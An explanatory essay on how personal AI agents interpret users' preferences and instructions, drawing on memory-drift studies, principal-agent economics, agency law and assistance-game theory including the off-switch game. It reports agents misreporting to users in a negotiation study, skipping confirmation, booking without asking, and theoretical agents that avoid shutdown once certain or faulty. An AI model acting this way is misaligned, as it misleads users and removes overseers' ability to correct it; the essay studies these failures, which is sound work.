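Income has at least some bearing on what a person might pay for a flight. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied memories that have no bearing on the task. In one of their scenarios, the agent has stored that its user skims novels quickly. At work, she asks it to merge a large product catalogue. Before merging, the agent has to choose how thoroughly to check the data, and it picks "quick" over "comprehensive". The agent may be right that she is impatient, but the way she reads novels is no reason to risk errors in the catalogue.

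Their test set, MEMDRIFT, contains 105 such scenarios across seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each pairs a work task with memories of a personal leaning toward speed, thrift, simplicity, risk or self-reliance. The researchers identified the settings that mattered in each task and counted how many the model set to a worse value than it had chosen without memories. Across the eight models, 5 to 12 percent of these settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38 to 83 percent with memories of a personal leaning.

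Those rates come from what Dabas and colleagues call a worst-case test, so they don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 go wrong as often as possible. The memories also tended to share words with the settings. To remove that overlap, the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios. After the swap, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4, so shared wording explains only part of the failure.

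Memory systems can make the problem worse. The researchers found that three widely used ones often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference. A remark about reading novels then reaches the model as a general instruction to be quick, with no mention of novels.

Measurements inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggest that biased memories affect it much as instructions do. The memories shifted its internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed or accept risk. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

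Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories only reduced its rate from 50 to 33 percent. A separate filter removed every biased memory from MEMDRIFT, where the line between home and work is unusually clear. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. One memory relevant to planning meals was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which implies that she is a vegetarian. A filter that looks for memories on the same topic as the request would probably miss it.

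### From a liking to a permission

An agent can also come to treat a preference as permission the person never gave. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user whose preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent takes it as permission to skip confirmation. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) investigates this risk, in which ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved, gradually make an agent less likely to check before it acts.

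Someone who likes fast checkout wants little fuss once she has decided to buy. No amount of evidence that she likes it gives the agent permission to skip confirmation, which would let the agent decide for her. She may like fast checkout because she always inspects her basket beforehand.

Shimizu and colleagues tested how far people separate a good match from permission to buy. Fifteen annotators played the part of shoppers and chose the most an agent could do without checking with them. In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, was in stock at a normal price, and could be returned. The annotators still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements, and in nearly all of those they asked the agent to confirm first. The profiles came from real shoppers' purchase and review histories, but the annotators were standing in for those shoppers and spending no money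 of their own. The exact share means little for that reason, but a good match was plainly not enough for many of the annotators.

Ding and colleagues recommend that agents store each preference with its scope (the tasks, tools and period it covers) and a record of who authorised the agent to act on it. An agent could narrow the scope by itself but could not widen it unnoticed. Few systems work this way. Only 72 of the 435 works they reviewed dealt with authority over stored information. They also complain that tests of personalisation reward agents for applying preferences but never for leaving one aside. Jiang and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v3* does test for this, for example with a general question that the agent should answer without mentioning the user's tastes.

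### The case for reading past the words

Doing exactly what the person says would be the simplest way to avoid all these errors, but people's instructions leave out much of what they want, and the agent often knows what is missing. In a test reported in *HabitusMem* (2026), a dog owner wrote that she had forgotten to buy dog food and wanted some delivered home. She gave no brand, flavour, size or address. The agent found what it needed in its memory, and it ordered and paid for the same product in all four trials. An agent that used only the words of her request would have had to ask her for facts she had already supplied.

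These two premises justify filling in what a request leaves open. Justifying a change to what it states requires a third premise, that an instruction is only a means to a result, so the agent should pursue the result when the two conflict. Sometimes this is clearly right. If the cheapest flight lands after the meeting the traveller is flying to attend, buying it would defeat the purpose of the trip.

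But the third premise can also justify almost any substitution, because an agent can always describe the result broadly enough. For example, an agent could justify booking business class by describing the result as "a pleasant journey". Suppose the dog owner had asked for the cheapest food. Her salary would be no reason to buy an expensive brand instead. A better reason would be her stored remark that the brand is expensive but she'll keep buying it as long as the dog likes it, since that concerns the same purchase and the same trade-off. Even that wouldn't be decisive, because she may have changed her mind.

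### The case for keeping to them

A request is usually the most recent and most specific evidence of what the person wants, which is an argument for obeying it literally. But people misspeak, and a standing rule may be years old.

A stronger premise is that the decision belongs to her, even if she decides badly. An agent may well predict her choices better than her instructions do, as happened with the lotteries in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but that does not give it the right to choose for her. However, this premise supports her authority over what she meant, and her words are only a guide to that. For example, the Australian who asked for a better place on a gym's waiting list had not authorised anyone to remove another customer from it.

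The best argument for following requests literally is that people can check whether the agent obeyed. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight and the agent buys an expensive one, she can compare it with the lowest fare. If the agent is free to pursue its own idea of what suits her, she has no such standard. Mistakes also become harder to correct. She can see which instruction to change when the agent follows a bad one, but if it overrides a good one without telling her, she may blame the airline's prices. The argument is weakest for vague requests, such as "something nice for my mother", because there is little to check.

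Under these premises, the agent may fill gaps but needs a justification for replacing anything the person specified. The time of the traveller's meeting is a good justification, because it concerns this trip and she would immediately recognise it as her own reason. Her wealth is a poor one, because it explains only why she could put up with a higher fare. The decision is harder when people ask on impulse for things they would reject on reflection, because an agent that overrode every request it judged impulsive could justify almost any override.

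Even a well-founded inference doesn't always justify buying something different from what the person requested. The agent that notices that the ticket conflicts with the meeting could instead hold off on buying it and tell her why. The delay does her little harm if she answers before the fare goes up.

### What the developers ask of their models

Two leading developers publish documents on how their models should handle such conflicts, and neither wants literal obedience. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It describes the company's intentions for its Claude models and plays a central part in their training. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and says Claude should care about people's "deep interests and intentions". An agent could cite a traveller's deep interests to book the faster flight against her wishes. But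 Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which counts against overriding her.

The constitution generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and that they are most useful when errors have very serious consequences. By that reasoning, a model could use judgement when it recommends a flight and follow a firm rule when it pays for one, though the general passages on rules and judgement don't make this distinction.

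OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on who gave an instruction. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the higher one. Instructions come mainly from OpenAI, the developer who builds a product on the model, and the user. A guess about the user's wealth has no place in that ranking, so it could help a model interpret her request but could hardly override it. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

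An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, adds that models should try to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and avoid steering people to serve an agenda. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on requests based on false premises among the changes, but nothing about filling in missing details.

In their published guidance, Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and OpenAI more on an order of authority. That difference does not reliably predict how their models behave. In the lottery experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed people's written prompts over their past choices more often than GPT-5.4 did. When users in Priyanshu and colleagues' study asked for the cheapest flight, the gap between rich and poor was almost the same for Claude Opus 4.8 as for GPT-5. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour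 may not always match the constitution.

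## What principal-agent theory explains and what it leaves out

Employers have a similar problem with people, because they can write down how they want someone to act but can't be sure that he will. Economists study this problem with principal-agent theory. In the standard model, a principal can't see everything her human agent does, so she pays him for results, on terms that let him do well when she does.

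### Paying for results

Suppose the traveller hires a human travel agent to find a fare $300 below the usual price. He succeeds 80 percent of the time if he searches carefully and 30 percent of the time if he only glances at the first page of results. A careful search costs him $40 worth of time, and she can't tell which kind he did. Economists call this *hidden action*, or moral hazard. With a flat fee, he gains nothing by searching carefully. With a bonus of *b* dollars for finding the cheap fare, he gains if

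0.8*b* − 40 > 0.3*b*, or *b* > 80.

A bonus just above $80 costs her about $64 on average, while the careful search saves her an extra $150.

The bonus also makes his income depend on luck, because one careful search in five fails. If he dislikes risk, he will want higher pay to make up for it. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a principal can do better by also basing pay on anything that adds to what the result shows about the agent's effort. For example, if fares rose everywhere that week, a failed search is weak evidence of laziness, and the contract can allow for that.

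*Hidden information* is something the agent knows before the two agree on terms, such as how skilled he is. Suppose the 80 and 30 percent chances of finding the cheap fare now reflect skill instead of effort, and every travel agent claims to be skilled. The traveller can offer each agent a choice between a flat $40 and $60 paid only if he finds the cheap fare. The second offer is worth an average of $48 to a skilled agent and $18 to a less skilled one. If agents care only about average pay, the skilled ones choose it and the others take the flat fee, so their choices reveal their skill.

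In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose the travel agent has four hours to divide between searching for fares and checking connections and visa rules. Each of the first two hours on either job is worth $100 to the traveller, and each further hour is worth $20. An even split gives her $400, while four hours on fares give her $240. She can measure the money he saves but not the trouble he prevents. If she pays him a tenth of the savings, he earns $24 by spending all his time on fares and $20 by splitting it, so the bonus encourages him to do work worth $160 less to her. A flat fee would serve her better if he does a decent job without a bonus. Schools face the same problem when they pay teachers by test scores.

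### What changes with a personal agent

| | Standard model | Personal AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's interests | Differ from the principal's | May not exist |
| What the agent knows | More than the principal about the job | Often more about the job, but less about what she wants |
| Effort | Costs the agent something | Costs the agent nothing, as far as anyone knows |
| Pay and dismissal | Motivate the agent | Motivate the company behind it |
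| The principal's preferences | Clear enough to reward the right result | Often incomplete until she sees the options |

The biggest difference is that the agent lacks information about the principal's preferences. Suppose an agent gained exactly what the traveller gained, so that no contract could improve its motives. If it started with equal probabilities for the three values of *w*, it would still buy flight B, which is wrong for one of the three possible travellers. Better incentives, economists' usual remedy, wouldn't help because the agent still wouldn't know what an hour is worth to her. The car sellers faced this specification hazard when they wrote prompts for their negotiating agents.

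*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give an AI agent a reward function that leaves it no reason to shirk. Such an agent still may not do what its principal wants, because nobody can be sure what goals a trained model has picked up. In one experiment the paper cites, a model trained to write insecure code also began suggesting that users hire an assassin to solve their marital problems. Researchers also disagree about whether current models have stable preferences. Developers therefore have to establish that an agent has no interests that conflict with its principal's, and users shouldn't assume it.

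Pay and dismissal have little direct effect on software. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an AI agent doesn't worry about lawsuits or lost wages as a person would. Developers do use numerical rewards in training, but a traveller can't dock an agent's pay after a bad booking. She can cancel her subscription, and the lost revenue may lead the company to build a better agent, but this helps her only if she noticed that the booking was bad.

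The result about multiple tasks applies well to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the agent being lazy. An agent that pursues only the lowest fare will accept a 20-hour layover to save a dollar. Software can pursue the measured goal much further than a human travel agent, who might tire of searching or feel embarrassed to suggest such a trip.

### Why human contracts can be short

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem with the difficulty of specifying a reward function.

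Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in a 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They argued that human contracts work despite their gaps because the parties share a culture and a legal system, which supply terms that nobody wrote down. A travel agent whose contract mentions only price still knows not to book a customer through a country that would refuse her entry, because he knows what customers usually expect and that people would blame him for ignoring it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that AI researchers try to build systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

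Language models now learn many of these shared norms in training, but a model can't tell from them whether this traveller values an hour at $10 or $40, and neither could a human travel agent who had never met her.

When many people use agents, wrong guesses could also affect prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that independent mistakes with no overall direction would largely cancel out in a big market. Agents built on the same few models could instead share a bias, for example toward one marketplace, and prices would then reflect that bias as well as what people want. But in a model by Dai and Koh, the agents' distorted choices can push prices down enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

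### Whose agent it is

The classical problem returns when someone other than the user has influence over the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers with such influence "shadow principals". They do have rival interests, and they know things about the agent that the user doesn't. She may believe she alone controls it. Stocker and Lehr also note that the better an agent serves her, the more she will trust it, which makes her more vulnerable if someone later turns it against her.

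Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a record player for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller offers the same model for $300. It might choose the more expensive seller because that seller pays the agent's developer a commission, or because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits values the developer trained into the agent. In both cases the user pays less than her limit and has no reason to complain, but she could have saved another $50.

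Some conflicts are part of an assistant's intended design. In an example from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a customer asks a store's assistant for a competitor's product. In the approved answer, the assistant declines and offers the store's own products. Desai and Riedl observe that such an assistant would legally be the store's agent, not the customer's. Shoppers expect a shop assistant to promote the store's products, but they would have good reason to object if an agent they thought of as their own did the same.

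The theory of hidden action suggests showing the user more of what the agent did, such as a list of the offers it rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues support disclosing conflicts of interest but doubt it is enough, because users need the time and skill to judge what they read, and an alternative if they dislike it. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. Someone would still have to detect violations, and Project Deal suggests that users may be poor at this. Its participants rated deals made by a weaker agent just as fair as those made by a stronger one.

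### When the principal is watching

Studies of human negotiators have found that they can bargain differently when the people they represent are involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is also true of AI agents in 11,200 negotiations, with eight models and seven games, including selling a bicycle and splitting $100. In half of the negotiations, each agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In the other half, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent could consult this user privately and needed the user's consent for a deal, but the user couldn't see the agents' messages to each other.

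The researchers also tried a user who answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you", and one who gave real guidance at first and then only stock replies.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct toward the user | Negotiations with misconduct toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Stock replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% | About 4% |
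| Guidance at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | About 4% |
| Full | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An active user raised her side's payout, and about half the gain came from the first conversation. Some of the gain came at the other side's expense, since one party can get more of a $100 split only if the other gets less. There was no significant improvement in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and both could gain from a good trade.

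The misconduct was mostly misreporting. In one negotiation, an agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. In another, an agent told a passive user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and then blamed "the system". Agents also presented flexible wishes as firm limits in 17 percent of negotiations with a user, compared with 3 percent without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50 percent of negotiations, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

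The 14.3 percent doesn't show that an audience makes agents less honest with their users, because an agent without a user has no user to mislead. The rise in misconduct toward the other side is a fairer comparison. Negotiations with a user lasted longer and so gave more opportunities for misconduct, but this explained only about a third of the rise. The experiment also changed two things at once, since agents with a user had to ask for the preferences that agents without one received in writing. The users were simulated, and another language model judged the agents' conduct.

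In the standard model, a human agent misleads his principal because he gains by it. Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an AI agent's misconduct and the payout it achieved. A principal could therefore tell almost nothing about the agent's honesty from the results of a negotiation, and rewarding good results would do little to discourage dishonesty. To judge whether her agent had been honest, she would need to see the conversation between the agents.

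### When an imperfect agent is good enough

People often hire human agents whose interests differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge high fees, because those agents are good at their work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it makes sense to delegate to an AI agent despite such differences. In the paper's model, the principal is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which options it can find or use (its *reach*).

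Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values. A theorem that Kevin Dorst and colleagues published in 2021 shows that she should let it make every possible decision only if she totally trusts its estimates. Total trust means that whenever she learns the agent expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she also expects it to be worth at least that much.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if an agent's values may differ from the principal's, delegating every decision to it requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. This is because delegating every decision includes delegating the choice between any two options that they rank differently.

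For example, suppose the traveller values an hour at $20 and her agent acts as if she valued it at $30. The agent would book a flight that saves twelve hours for an extra $300, or $25 an hour, and she wouldn't, so she shouldn't delegate every choice to it. But if she delegates only choices where saving an hour costs less than $20 or more than $30, the agent will always choose as she would, and the misalignment will do no harm.

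When Alice can't rule out disagreements with Bob, she has to compare her average payoff from deciding herself with her average payoff from letting him decide. In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, she can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the values that isn't in the box, so letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33 if he shared her interests. But Bob also gains 4 or loses 3 when the box is opened, with equal chances, and he takes this into account. Letting him decide therefore gives her an average of only 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

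In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach only three boxes and Bob can also reach two better ones. She averages 0.67 per box alone and 1.90 through Bob. If he charged a fee, their interests would conflict, but she would still gain if the fee were below 1.23 per box. Similarly, a travel agent that searches hundreds of itineraries might be worth using even if it slightly misjudges the value of her time. Greater reach can also do harm, since an agent with access to her savings, unlike a search engine, could misspend them.

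These results assume that both parties choose rationally by weighing probabilities, which language models may not do. The principal also needs to know roughly how far the agent's values differ from hers. She can't easily estimate this if a shadow principal is hiding its influence, so the theory is easier to apply to a known fee than to a secret commission.

Sometimes a principal benefits from an agent with different preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that someone who badly wants a deal may do better by sending a negotiator who doesn't. A user can give an AI agent such preferences by writing them down. But suppose the seller of the used Camry tells her agent to refuse anything below $21,000, and the buyer tells his to refuse anything above $19,000. The agents won't agree, and the two people lose the $4,000 they could have shared.

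### How a human agent must read instructions

Courts have long had to deal with incomplete instructions. Under American agency law, a human agent has authority to do what the principal told him to do and what he reasonably understands her to want at the time he acts. His understanding is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same knowledge, would have shared it.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She says it's urgent and picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He can send it for $75, $100 or $150 and chooses the $150 service. He probably has the authority to do so, since she stressed the urgency and set no price limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a similar example with a $100 limit. The assistant could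 then reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post had been unreliable. If he spent $150, he would have to pay the extra $50 himself.

By the same test, if the traveller had asked for the cheapest flight, her wealth would not give a human agent authority to spend another $300, because he couldn't reasonably believe she had agreed to it. The test also takes account of what the agent knows, so an assistant who had read years of her emails would have to meet a higher standard than one who started yesterday.

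A human agent also owes his principal loyalty, which means acting for her benefit and not his own. This duty lets her leave a great deal out of her requests, such as "don't take a commission from the airline."

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a guide to what developers should build, though they don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the agent that bought the $350 record player could pass all three tests. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to build agents that are also loyal to the user and that tell the businesses they deal with that an AI agent is acting for someone. They also suggest that an agent explain how it understands a request before doing anything it can't undo, though they warn that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision.

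Other parts of the law don't carry over. A human agent agrees to serve his principal and can be made to pay for exceeding his authority. Software can't agree to serve or be made to pay, so any loss falls on the user, the company or the other party. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which a Canadian tribunal rejected in 2024. Desai and Riedl likewise want companies to remain responsible for their agents. But if a human agent interprets a vague instruction reasonably, the principal has to accept the result even if she regrets it. By that standard, a traveller who gave her agent wide discretion might have to pay for a sensible-looking flight she never wanted.

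## When the agent should act, ask or defer

A traveller would rather an agent ask before booking a flight, since she might have to pay for one she doesn't want. But an agent that asked about everything would save her little work. For each decision, the agent can *act* on its estimate of her preferences, *ask* her for information and then decide, or *defer*, which means proposing an action and leaving the decision to her.

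### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent has watched her choose flight B over flight A, and so assigns probabilities of 0.07, 0.43 and 0.50 to *w*, the value she places on an hour, being $10, $40 and $100. On her next trip, a faster flight costs $600 more and saves ten hours, so it is worth taking if she values an hour at more than $60.

| *w* (dollars per hour) | Probability | Gain from the faster flight |
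|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | −$500 |
| 40 | 0.43 | −$200 |
| 100 | 0.50 | $400 |

Buying the faster flight gains her about $79 on average, so an agent that has to decide alone should buy it. If the agent knew *w*, it would buy the flight only if she were the $100 traveller, and the average gain would be 0.50 × $400 = $200. Knowing *w* is therefore worth about $121, and the agent should ask her if the interruption costs her less than that.

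An answer that might be mistaken is worth less. If she answered wrongly one time in ten, following her answer would gain her about $168 on average, and asking her would be worth $89. Asking is also worth less when the stakes are lower. If the agent had the same doubts about a choice with one-hundredth as much money at stake, a perfect answer would be worth $1.21, which may not justify disturbing her.

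An agent that is certain *w* is $100 expects to gain $400 by buying. It believes her answer couldn't change its decision, so it sees no value in asking. If she really values an hour at $40, it still buys without asking and loses her $200. The agent that misread her five work bookings was in almost this position. Agents can use this calculation to decide which of their doubts to raise, but not to find doubts they should have and don't. The calculation also assumes that she has a settled preference to report, although a question can help create the preference it asks about.

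### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, an agent serves a person's reward function without knowing it and learns it by interacting with that person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by a set of states, the actions open to each player, the way those actions change the state, and a reward function

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*),

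where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ is the human's action, *a*ᴿ is the robot's and *θ* stands for what the person wants. The person knows *θ*. The agent has only a prior over it, which both players know. At each step both see the state and act, and both receive the same reward. In the flight example, *θ* is *w*.

The agent always tries to maximise the reward of the person it acts for, whatever that reward is, but it doesn't adopt her tastes as its own. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring her some without coming to want coffee itself.

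Because the person and the agent share a reward, both benefit when she teaches it her preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this and assumed she was working alone would learn only that *θ* is below 0.5. If it had considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her work is worth only 1, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

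She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people do what is best for them at the time. A traveller who knows her agent is learning from her may likewise book a flight partly to show it what she prefers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when an agent would let a person stop it. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value to her, *U*. It can act immediately without asking her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

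If the agent buys the faster flight immediately, she gains $79 on average. If it proposes the flight instead and she always decides correctly, she accepts only when the flight is worth $400 to her, and her average gain is $200. Letting her stop the purchase therefore gains her $121 more on average. Asking for *w* would also gain her $121, because her decision already shows the agent all it needs to know, which is whether the flight would help or harm her.

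The general argument has four premises:

- The agent cares only about her reward.
- It thinks the action might help her and might harm her.
- She stops the action if it would harm her, and only then.
- Waiting costs nothing.

If the person always judges correctly whether an action is harmful, waiting for their decision prevents every harmful action and no helpful one. The agent therefore has a positive incentive to leave its off switch alone, even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good. By contrast, an agent with the fixed objective of buying the fastest flight would have a reason to avoid being stopped, because stopping it would prevent the purchase.

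An agent should be as uncertain about what its principal wants as its evidence warrants. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it will ignore good evidence and propose the wrong things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop an agent when they should let it continue. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

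The noisily rational model shows when the agent no longer has an incentive to defer. With a sensitivity of 0.01 per dollar, the traveller would accept the faster flight 98 percent of the time if it were worth $400 to her, and 12 percent of the time if it would leave her $200 worse off. Waiting for her decision would then gain her $186 on average, compared with $79 from buying immediately. With a sensitivity of 0.001, those percentages become 60 and 45, and waiting gains her only $68, so the agent would serve her better by buying without consulting her.

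For an agent whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, *π*′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait if it is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her, and less if it strongly favours one option and she is likely to overrule it. If the agent is completely certain, it defers only if she never makes mistakes.

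This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a dependable veto, because an agent that underestimates her judgement will wrongly exclude her from the decision. The model assigns value to her decision only as information and leaves out her right to decide about her own money.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The theorem also requires the agent to have the right beliefs about what she might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses what happens when a programming error breaks this condition. In its game, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1, with both values of *θ* equally likely. In one agent out of ten, a reversed sign makes the −50 look like 54. That agent always gambles, because it expects the gamble to yield 2 or 54 and the safe action only 1. It ignores any instruction to stop for the same reason.

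There is a 5 percent chance that the agent is faulty and *θ* is 1, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. Nothing else in the game can make up for that, so she loses on average whatever she tells the agent to do. But if the agent's builders hard-code it to obey a stop command, she can order the safe action and stop the agent if it gambles, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9.

Carey therefore argues that whether the agent stops should depend on one small, verified component, not on the entire prior being correct. Even this can fail. In another version of the game, the faulty agent knows about the stop command and takes a route on which the person can't give it. Later work on assistance games still commonly assumes a correct prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, assumes that both players know the distribution from which the person's goal is drawn.

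A travel agent could have a milder form of this fault. If its prior left out the possibility that the traveller is saving for a flat, it might treat her "no" as a mistake and propose the same flight again.

### When the agent has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that an agent that defers because it is uncertain what people want will stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that considers three possible accounts of what people want. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. The programmers know which one, but the agent doesn't. Suppose a compromise between the two would score 5 under either, while shutting down and leaving people to act alone would score 7. If those were the only options, the agent would accept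 shutdown. But it could score 10 by avoiding shutdown, learning which account is right, and then pursuing that one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limit. In their game the agent can learn about *U* only from the person's decision to stop it. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

One reply is that an agent no longer needs to defer to people once it has learned exactly what they want, which is reassuring only if its learning leads to the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an agent would accept input about the colour but learn nothing from complaints about the paperclips. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore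 strongest when combined with Carey's, since uncertainty protects people only from mistakes the agent treats as possible.

A personal agent also has a reason to keep checking a person's preferences, because its record of them gradually goes out of date. But it will keep checking only if its designers accounted for the possibility that preferences change.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

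Even a rational person and a well-informed agent may do better if the agent doesn't always wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is of the older kind, which works only on 1.0, or the newer kind, which works only on 2.0. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and running the code is worth these amounts to her:

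| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −2 | 6 |

If the agent always waits and can't tell the user which code it has, she should stop it on version 1.0 and let it run the code on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs the older code immediately and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75, and she can infer from its waiting that it has the newer code.

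When the agent asks, it should share what it knows. If it asks only "Shall I go ahead?", the user has to guess. She can decide correctly if it says, "This code works only on version 2.0. Shall I run it?" The agent also needs to understand what she saw. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will respect requests to shut down under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that she never requests a shutdown when none is needed.

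### Assistance at a larger scale

Most assistance games that researchers have solved are tiny, with perhaps ten goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed adds one point, and each mistake subtracts one.

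An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning, two jobs that the standard method learns together. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

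A simulated human builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often learned from this unspoken correction and removed the others like them.

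These results show that an agent can account for its uncertainty about a person's goal when it plans, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the assistant's success depended on a good model of how people build, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The participants also had a complete blueprint in front of them, and anyone could undo a mistake by breaking a block. Someone choosing a nonrefundable flight may have no such clear plan and no way to undo a mistake.

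Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to fool the user. They have not yet tested this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a theoretical paper, presents efficient methods for assistance games in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

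### Agents that act without leave

Agents on sale today often fail to ask before acting. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes Annica Benning, whose agent booked a table at a New York restaurant and told her afterwards. The agent knew she had other plans that night. The restaurant charged $50 per person for not turning up, but agreed to waive the fee.

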